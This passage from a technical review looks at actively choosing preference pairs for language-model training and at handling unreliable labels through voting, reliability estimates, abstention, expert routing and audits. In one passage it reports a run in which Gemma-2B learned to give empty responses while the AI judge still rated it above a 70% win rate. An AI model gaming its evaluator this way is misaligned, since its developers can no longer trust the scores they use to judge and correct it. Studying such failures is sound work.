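For language models, DRTS and DeltaUCB did far better than random choice, while the three older rules did worse. The gains in the table somewhat overstate the benefit, because more than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. Without that benchmark, both methods still clearly beat random choice, with average gains of 8.3 points for DRTS and 6.7 for DeltaUCB, compared with 3.6 for random choice.

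The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random choice in the table. The language model gains held up better, at 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

The method in the last row of the table always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and treats the large model's response as better. Surprisingly, it had the best average for language models without any labeler judgments. Much of the benefit in this setting therefore seems to come from showing the model a good response next to a bad one rather than from the label. A label on a pair with an obvious winner carries almost no information by the formula above, but the pair can still be excellent training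 material.

The results differed for reward models. The method without labels did much worse than random choice, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. InfoMax did slightly better than random choice, but by less than their threshold for significance. Labels therefore matter more to a developer who needs a reward model than to one who trains a language model directly on the pairs.

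The two studies may have reached different conclusions because their response pools differed. Both favored pairs with a large estimated difference, but Oh and colleagues could choose only among responses from one model, which probably differed much less in quality. Melikidze and colleagues had a far more varied pool, and their results depended on that variety. Active selection may therefore be worthwhile when the pool is varied but add little when all the responses come from one model.

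The results also depend on the training method. Random choice did much better with two alternatives to direct preference optimization, but only with large amounts of data. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods and needed far fewer pairs.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger saving. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its system matched the performance of ordinary training on 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the effect of choosing uncertain pairs with that of other improvements. The new system updated the model after every 64 labels and included a change that kept training stable, whereas the ordinary version collected all its responses from the starting model. The paper's projected 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

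### Noise, poor estimates or interchangeable pairs?

Active selection can fail for at least three reasons. The labels may be too noisy, the algorithm may estimate its own uncertainty poorly, or the pairs may all be about equally useful, so that there is nothing to gain from choosing among them.

Label noise can't fully explain why active selection fails. It failed on the questions about photographs even though nearly all the labels were correct. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random selection beat active selection in every comparison where the labels came from a GPT-5 model, and the GPT-5 models were probably the most accurate judges in the study. Uy's simulation also suggests that moderate random errors reduce the benefit of active selection without reversing it.

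Poor uncertainty estimates are the best explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, since they measured the problem directly. They used an early ensemble, and newer systems take steps to keep the ensemble members different. But better estimates would not have helped the methods that Karamcheti and colleagues tested, because those models' uncertainty was justified for the questions they could not learn to answer.

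The choice of pairs clearly mattered in the varied pool, where the average gain ranged from 1.6 to 12.7 points depending on the selection rule. There is also some support for the idea that pairs are interchangeable, since one of the photograph models gained only 2 points when its training data doubled from half of the pool to all of it. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models have learned so much from pretraining that almost any sample of their responses is enough to adjust their behavior, which may be true when the responses come from one model.

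Noise may still explain part of that range. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB often paired two strong answers, which Melikidze and colleagues consider a noisier signal. But those pairs also contain no bad response to learn from, and the success of the method that uses no labels suggests that this matters a great deal. Relabeling the same pairs with a more accurate judge would help separate the two effects, because better labels would make little difference if the problem is the lack of a bad response.

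These studies don't show what would happen with human labelers. Oh and colleagues used AI labelers, as did Melikidze and colleagues, so neither study tests whether people judge unfamiliar responses reliably. Asghari and colleagues simulated human choices with a reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula, which doesn't account for familiarity.

An AI judge's mistakes can also go unnoticed if the same judge evaluates the result. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B learned to give empty responses. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, but the model's win rate according to the judge was above 70%. Benchmarks with checkable answers are safer, and Melikidze and colleagues included two, for mathematics and for following instructions. On these, DRTS beat random choice by 3.1 and 2.2 points, while DeltaUCB gained 1.6 points on one and lost 0.3 on the other.

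By a rough break-even calculation, a sixfold saving in labels would disappear if labelers were right 75% of the time on random pairs but only about 60% of the time on selected ones. Selection rules that seek large differences between responses may instead raise labelers' accuracy, at least where the worse responses are obviously bad.

A direct test would need four models. Researchers would draw an active batch and a random batch from the same pool, get both human labels and trusted labels for each, and train one model on each combination. If active selection produced the better model with trusted labels but not with human ones, unreliable labels would be canceling its benefit. If it produced the worse model with both, the problem would be the selection rule or the pool.

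## How can a collection process detect and handle unreliable labels?

A label can be wrong because the labeler was careless, shares a bias with many others, or doesn't know enough to judge. Most remedies deal with only one of these problems, and the cheapest deal with carelessness.

### Asking more people

The simplest remedy is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. This reduces noise if each labeler does clearly better than chance and their mistakes are independent.

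| Accuracy of one labeler | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 32% |

The last row shows that voting makes the result worse when labelers share a bias, such as a strong typicality bias. Voting also helps little when labelers lack knowledge, because five people who are nearly guessing are not much better than one.

Repeated labels use a budget inefficiently even when the errors are random. One label at 75% accuracy provides 0.19 bits of information. Five labels on the same pair provide only 0.61 bits, compared with 0.94 bits for single labels on five different pairs, because the later votes mostly repeat the earlier ones. A developer who wants the majority verdict of five labels can save about a quarter of the cost by stopping as soon as one response has three votes, since the remaining votes can't change the result.

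Repeated labels are more useful for diagnosing errors, especially if they come from different kinds of people. If five general readers favor one proof and five mathematicians favor the other, the general readers probably missed something. Labels from either group alone would be unanimous and would not reveal the problem.

### Letting labelers say that they cannot tell

Letting labelers abstain when they don't know the answer keeps some guesses out of the data. Abstentions can also be informative. For example, *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) analyzes a learner that has to find the boundary between two classes when labelers abstain more often near it.

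In the simplest case, items lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label changes from "no" to "yes" at an unknown threshold. The algorithm repeatedly requests labels at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. If labelers abstain significantly more often at the midpoint than at the quarter point, the threshold must be closer to the midpoint. The algorithm then discards the first quarter of the line and repeats the process on the rest. It also compares the labels themselves, and acts on whichever evidence becomes significant first.

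Using abstentions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to locate a threshold. If labelers at a distance Δ from the threshold answer with probability of about Δ^α, and their accuracy exceeds 50% by about Δ^β, a learner that relies on the labels needs on the order of ε^(−α−2β) questions to locate the threshold to within ε. A learner that uses the abstentions needs on the order of ε^(−α). When α = β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 questions against 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method would still work if the labels were close to random. It fails if the abstention rate is flat around the threshold, because the abstentions then give no information about where the threshold is.

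For preference pairs, the boundary is the point where two responses are equally good, so the result holds only if labelers abstain mainly on near-ties. If they abstain because they can't follow either proof, abstentions will be most common around unfamiliar content, and the algorithm will search for the boundary in the wrong place. Separate buttons for "about equal" and "cannot tell" would distinguish the two kinds of abstention.

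Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, consider labelers with blind spots, meaning subjects they don't know enough about to label. The algorithm learns two things at once: the correct labels, and where each labeler is likely to abstain. One version picks the item with the highest value of

1 − a² − (1 − a)² Σ p²

Here a is the estimated chance that the labeler abstains, and the sum runs over the predicted probabilities of the possible labels. With two equally likely labels, the score is 0.5 if the labeler is certain to answer, rises to 0.67 if the chance of abstention is one in three, and falls to 0 if abstention is certain. The rule therefore tests the edges of a blind spot but avoids its center, where abstentions would use up the budget. The abstention estimates can carry over to the labeler's next session.

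However, the method assumes that every label a person does give is correct. That is most doubtful for persuasive wrong responses, because labelers have no reason to think they can't judge them. The pairs that labelers skip need to go to a different labeler, because discarding them would remove many of the unfamiliar responses that active selection was supposed to add to the training set.

### Estimating reliability from the labels

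If several people label the same pairs, their pattern of agreement contains information about who is reliable. Most methods that use this information go back to a procedure that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

1. Guess the correct label for each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each labeler's answers with these guesses to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake.
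3. Recalculate the probability of each possible correct label, giving more weight to labelers who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This procedure improves on a simple majority when a minority of labelers are careless, but it can fail badly if most labelers share a bias. For example, three labelers might always pick the more familiar response while two others pick the better one 90% of the time, on pairs where the familiar response is better half the time. The three biased labelers always agree with each other, so the procedure rates them as perfectly reliable. The two good labelers agree with them on half of the pairs, the same rate as guessing, so the procedure gives their labels no weight.

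Other models let accuracy depend on the pair as well as the person. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a reliability factor β and assumes that each labeler's β is known. Its algorithm chooses which labeler to ask, and it often learns more from a less skilled one. A perfect labeler always picks the better of two responses, so their choices show which is better but not by how much. A less skilled labeler picks the worse response more often when the two are close in quality, so the frequency of these mistakes indicates the size of the difference.

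That inference is sound only if mistakes become more common as the difference shrinks. If labelers are right 60% of the time about two unfamiliar proofs whose rewards differ by 3, a model with β at 1 will estimate the difference as 0.4. Giving each pair its own difficulty, separate from the difference in reward, would avoid this error. But the usual version assumes that labelers guess at random on the hardest possible pair, so it still cannot represent a pair that most people get wrong.

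Two recent methods use reliability estimates in training language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) closely follows the 1979 procedure. For each labeler, the method estimates a table of nine probabilities: how often the person answers "A", "tie" or "B" for each of the three possible correct answers. The table can show, for example, that a labeler overuses "tie". The method then reduces each labeler's table to one reliability score and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable labelers agree.

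On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 labelers, the average reliability was 0.65. The procedure classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, and removed them from training. Across two datasets, two base models and three training methods, the procedure improved 32 of 36 benchmark scores, typically by one or two points. Some of the removed pairs were probably near-ties, and removing those does little harm. But the procedure would also classify a pair as a tie if half of the labelers missed a clear difference, and it can't distinguish the two cases.

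Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also use the model in training as a source of evidence about each label. Let p be the model's current probability for the choice that the labeler made, and η the labeler's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training treats each label as correct with probability w and reversed with probability 1 − w, and each labeler's η moves toward the average w of their labels. When η is 0.9, w is 0.90 if the model is undecided, 0.99 if the model gave the labeler's choice a 95% chance, and 0.32 if it gave that choice a 5% chance.

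The largest improvement reported for direct preference optimization was in a Mistral model, whose length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. That run started with η at 0.9, and starting values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave a win rate of only about 31%. The data for those runs did not identify the labelers, so the method treated all labels as if they came from one person. On MultiPref, where it could estimate 227 separate reliabilities, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama 3.

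The formula creates a problem for active selection. With p at 5%, a label would have a weight of 0.95 in ordinary training, but here its weight is w − p, or 0.27. If the labeler was right to prefer an unusual response, most of the label's benefit is lost. When the model is undecided, the weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. The method is therefore better suited to rules that select uncertain pairs than to correcting confident mistakes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it would then assign too much confidence to wrong labels.

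### Why one score per labeler is not enough

Both methods give each labeler a single reliability score. A labeler might be right on 90% of ordinary pairs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the pairs are unfamiliar, the labeler's overall accuracy is 85%. An algorithm that applies this figure to every pair will greatly overestimate the accuracy of labels on the unfamiliar ones.

| Vote of five labelers on an unfamiliar pair | Estimated chance that the majority is right | Actual chance |
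|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 85% | 40% |
| 4 to 1 | 99.5% | 23% |
| 5 to 0 | 99.98% | 12% |

The more strongly labelers agree, the further the estimate is from the truth. A better estimate of overall accuracy would not help, since 85% is already the correct average.

Active selection also makes the average less meaningful. If half of a batch is unfamiliar, the same people have an overall accuracy of 65%, and the algorithm will give too little weight to their good labels on ordinary pairs. A person who gets more of the unfamiliar pairs will also look less reliable than an equally skilled colleague. Huang and colleagues argue that estimating labels and reliabilities together avoids penalizing people who get many ambiguous pairs. But their model treats ambiguity only as a tie, so it will still penalize labelers for errors on pairs with a definite winner that is hard to recognize.

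### Errors that depend on the pair

Alternatively, the error rate can vary with the content. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) defines a noise function N(A, B), the probability that a labeler picks the wrong option given the features of both. N is constant if errors are spread evenly across pairs. Otherwise, it might be high when two options look alike or when an important detail is hard to see.

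They tested several such functions on simulated robots, with a program supplying labels and getting 10% to 40% of them wrong. The robots learned with RIME, a method that looks for wrong labels by checking which ones strongly contradict the reward model. In one condition, the program gave the wrong label on every pair for which the reward model predicted nearly equal scores. These were the final scores when 30% of the labels were wrong:

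| Robot | Errors spread evenly | Errors where the reward model was undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 473 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 195 |

At 40% wrong labels, the cheetah scored 309 when the errors were evenly spread and 2 when they were concentrated. With five runs per condition, this is the only difference that is clearly too large to be chance. The likely reason is that the filter misses wrong labels on pairs where the reward model has no firm prediction, since no label can strongly contradict it. Least-confident sampling deliberately selects such pairs, so a filter like RIME may be least useful on the pairs for which active selection most needs it.

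RIME came first among four methods in only 6% of the cheetah tests, even though the other three did nothing about wrong labels. This is a poor result, since a method no better than its rivals would come first about 25% of the time. RIME did somewhat better than that on the walker and the quadruped, where it came first in 37% and 44% of tests.

Errors on near-ties did much less damage than evenly spread errors in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They had a small AI judge, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, compare images of a pole balancing on a cart. The judge was wrong about 46% of the time, but mostly when the two images were nearly the same, and the system still learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the same share of errors was spread evenly, the system failed completely. Developers should therefore want to know how large the differences that labelers miss are, as well as how often labelers are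 wrong.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build variable reliability into the formula for a labeler's choice. They represent each response as a point in space and the labeler's ideal response as another point. If d_A and d_B are the squared distances from the ideal to the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_B − d_A) / (σ√(d_A² + d_B²))))

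The constant σ sets the overall noise level, and the difference d_B − d_A plays the same role as the difference in reward. The square root makes choices less reliable when the responses are far from the ideal. With σ at 0.5, a labeler picks the better response 78% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 3, but only 56% of the time if they are 11 and 13. The original Bradley-Terry formula, with reward equal to minus the squared distance, would give 88% in both cases.

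A selection rule based on this formula avoids near-ties and pairs so far apart that neither response is close to what the person wants. Nadagouda and colleagues assume this pattern of errors rather than estimating it from people's mistakes. Distance from the ideal also differs from unfamiliarity. An excellent proof by an unfamiliar method would be close to the ideal, so the formula would predict reliable labels for it.

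A model aimed at unusual responses needs two additions to the Bradley-Terry formula. Skill has to fall as a pair becomes less familiar, which represents lack of knowledge, and there has to be a term for typicality, which represents bias:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(u)(r_A − r_B) + α(t_A − t_B)]))

Here u is how unfamiliar the pair is to the labeler, and t is how typical each response is. If β is 1 on ordinary pairs and falls to 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, a quality difference of 1 between unfamiliar responses has the same effect as a difference of 0.3 between ordinary ones. A typicality bias that would normally change the outcome of only near-ties can then reverse much clearer preferences. Estimating β(u) and α requires pairs of known quality, because in preference labels alone, a preference for typical responses looks the same whether or not those responses are better.

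### Sending hard pairs to someone else

If a labeler lacks the knowledge to judge a pair of responses, the pair can go to a labeler who has that knowledge. The hard part is recognizing which pairs need such a labeler before paying for labels.

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* tried this with medical abstracts. A model predicted which sentences crowd workers would label badly, and its predictions correlated with measured difficulty at 0.55 to 0.62. The researchers then paid medical experts to re-mark the treatments studied in about 1,000 abstracts with many difficult sentences and 1,000 random ones. They kept the crowd's labels for the rest of the roughly 5,000 abstracts. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed treatments and false alarms.

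| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers only | 65.3 |
| Experts on random abstracts, crowd on the rest | 68.3 |
| Experts on difficult abstracts, crowd on the rest | 70.3 |

Expert labels on the 600 most difficult abstracts helped about as much as expert labels on 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Crowd workers mostly erred by missing treatments rather than by marking the wrong words, which is consistent with a lack of medical knowledge.

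Giving less weight to the most difficult fifth of the sentences did almost as well without any expert labels, raising F1 to 68.8. Weighting by predicted agreement among the crowd workers raised it only to 65.5. Difficulty and agreement are only weakly correlated (about 0.3), so a process that sends only contested items to experts will overlook many of the items that crowd workers get wrong.

Disagreement among AI models is another possible warning sign, and it can be measured without human labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three political science PhD students classify 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree. Model disagreement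 averaged about 0.08 for texts on which the three students were unanimous and about 0.25 for texts on which they split.

Many of these disagreements came from unclear instructions. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Before paying for experts or more labels, a developer should check whether labelers understand the question the same way. But disagreement among models can't reveal errors they all share, and the study had no known correct answers for measuring how common those errors are.

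In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find some of these confident errors. The model in training answers each problem eight times. If most of the answers match, the system normally labels a pair of answers itself, preferring the most common answer to the least common. If the answers vary, it sends the pair to a trusted labeler. It also sends the labeler some pairs on which the model was consistent, choosing the problems farthest from those the model is known to have solved correctly. It measures this distance using the model's internal representation of each problem.

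Distance was a good predictor of confident errors. In the fourth round of training with Llama 3 8B, the model's preferred answer was wrong in 83% to 87% of the consistent pairs that this rule selected, and in 70% to 74% of pairs when the researchers instead picked the least consistent ones from the same group. The model trained with this rule solved 43.6% of problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 39.4% for the best competing selection rule.

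The paper's theorem about mixing the two kinds of labels discounts the model's own labels by the same formula that gives the value of any noisy label. If a share ε of the model's labels is wrong at random, N of them are worth about N(1 − 2ε)² trusted labels. So 3,000 labels with 20% errors are worth 1,080 trusted ones, and 3,000 with 40% errors only 120. The theorem assumes random errors, but the confident errors that the system looks for are not random.

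The trusted labeler in these experiments was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, so the results show that the system finds pairs worth checking, but not that people could check them. Sending an unfamiliar pair to a human is no improvement if that person knows less than the model, as happened with the uncertain questions in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. If no specialist is available, critiques or debate may help an ordinary labeler. If they don't, it may be better to leave the pair out.

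### An audit with known answers

To choose among these remedies, a developer needs to know how accurate labelers are on different kinds of pairs. The most direct way to measure this is to mix pairs whose correct label is already known into the labelers' normal work, without marking them as tests.

Programs with thorough hidden tests are a good source of test pairs, as are proofs into which an expert has inserted an error of known severity. Each problem needs ordinary and unusual versions of its solutions, as in the experiment proposed earlier. Some of the incorrect solutions should come from the current language model, because training may have taught it mistakes that older test pairs don't contain. For AI judges, translated answers are an easy alternative.

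**Measuring familiarity.** The developer should decide how familiar each response is before looking at any labels. For human labelers, this means asking about their background and whether they know the method the response uses. The developer can record the response's perplexity separately.

**Number of labels.** Four combinations of ordinary and unusual responses and two sizes of quality difference make eight groups. With 200 labels per group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, or somewhat more if the same people label many of the pairs. The total is 1,600 labels, or 4% of a collection of 40,000. At 50 cents each, they would cost $800.

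**Reporting the results.** The report should have one accuracy figure for each group, with "about equal" and "cannot tell" answers counted separately. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Large difference in quality | Small difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses ordinary | 90% | 65% |
| Only the worse response unusual | 90% | 78% |
| Only the better response unusual | 60% | 37% |
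| Both responses unusual | 79% | 59% |

Comparing the two middle rows separates bias from lack of knowledge. Their accuracies of 90% and 60% have log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of 2.20 and 0.41. Half the difference between these log-odds, 0.90, measures the bias, which would make labelers choose the ordinary response 71% of the time when the two responses are equally good. The average of the log-odds, 1.30, corresponds to an accuracy of 79%, which is how often labelers would be right about these pairs if they had no bias. The remaining gap between 79% and the 90% for ordinary pairs is due to lack of knowledge or extra noise, and repeated labels from the same people would show how much is noise.

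If labelers favor familiar responses, the developer can include the measured bias in the choice formula when fitting the reward model, so that the model doesn't score responses higher just for being familiar. If labelers lack knowledge, the developer needs specialists, better assistance or fewer pairs of that kind. If the labels are noisy, the developer needs repeated labels. Low accuracy that occurs only on small differences is mostly harmless, unless the errors lean in one direction.

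Artificial pairs may differ from those the selection rule picks, so the developer should also have specialists with plenty of time judge a sample of actively selected pairs and a sample of random pairs. Comparing their judgments with the ordinary labels gives an error rate for each sample. The difference between the two rates shows how much active selection increases errors, which the developer can weigh against the number of labels it saves.

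This kind of audit works only where answers are right or wrong by a standard the developer accepts. For a poem or a joke, it could still measure how strongly labelers prefer familiar responses, but not whether that preference is mistaken.
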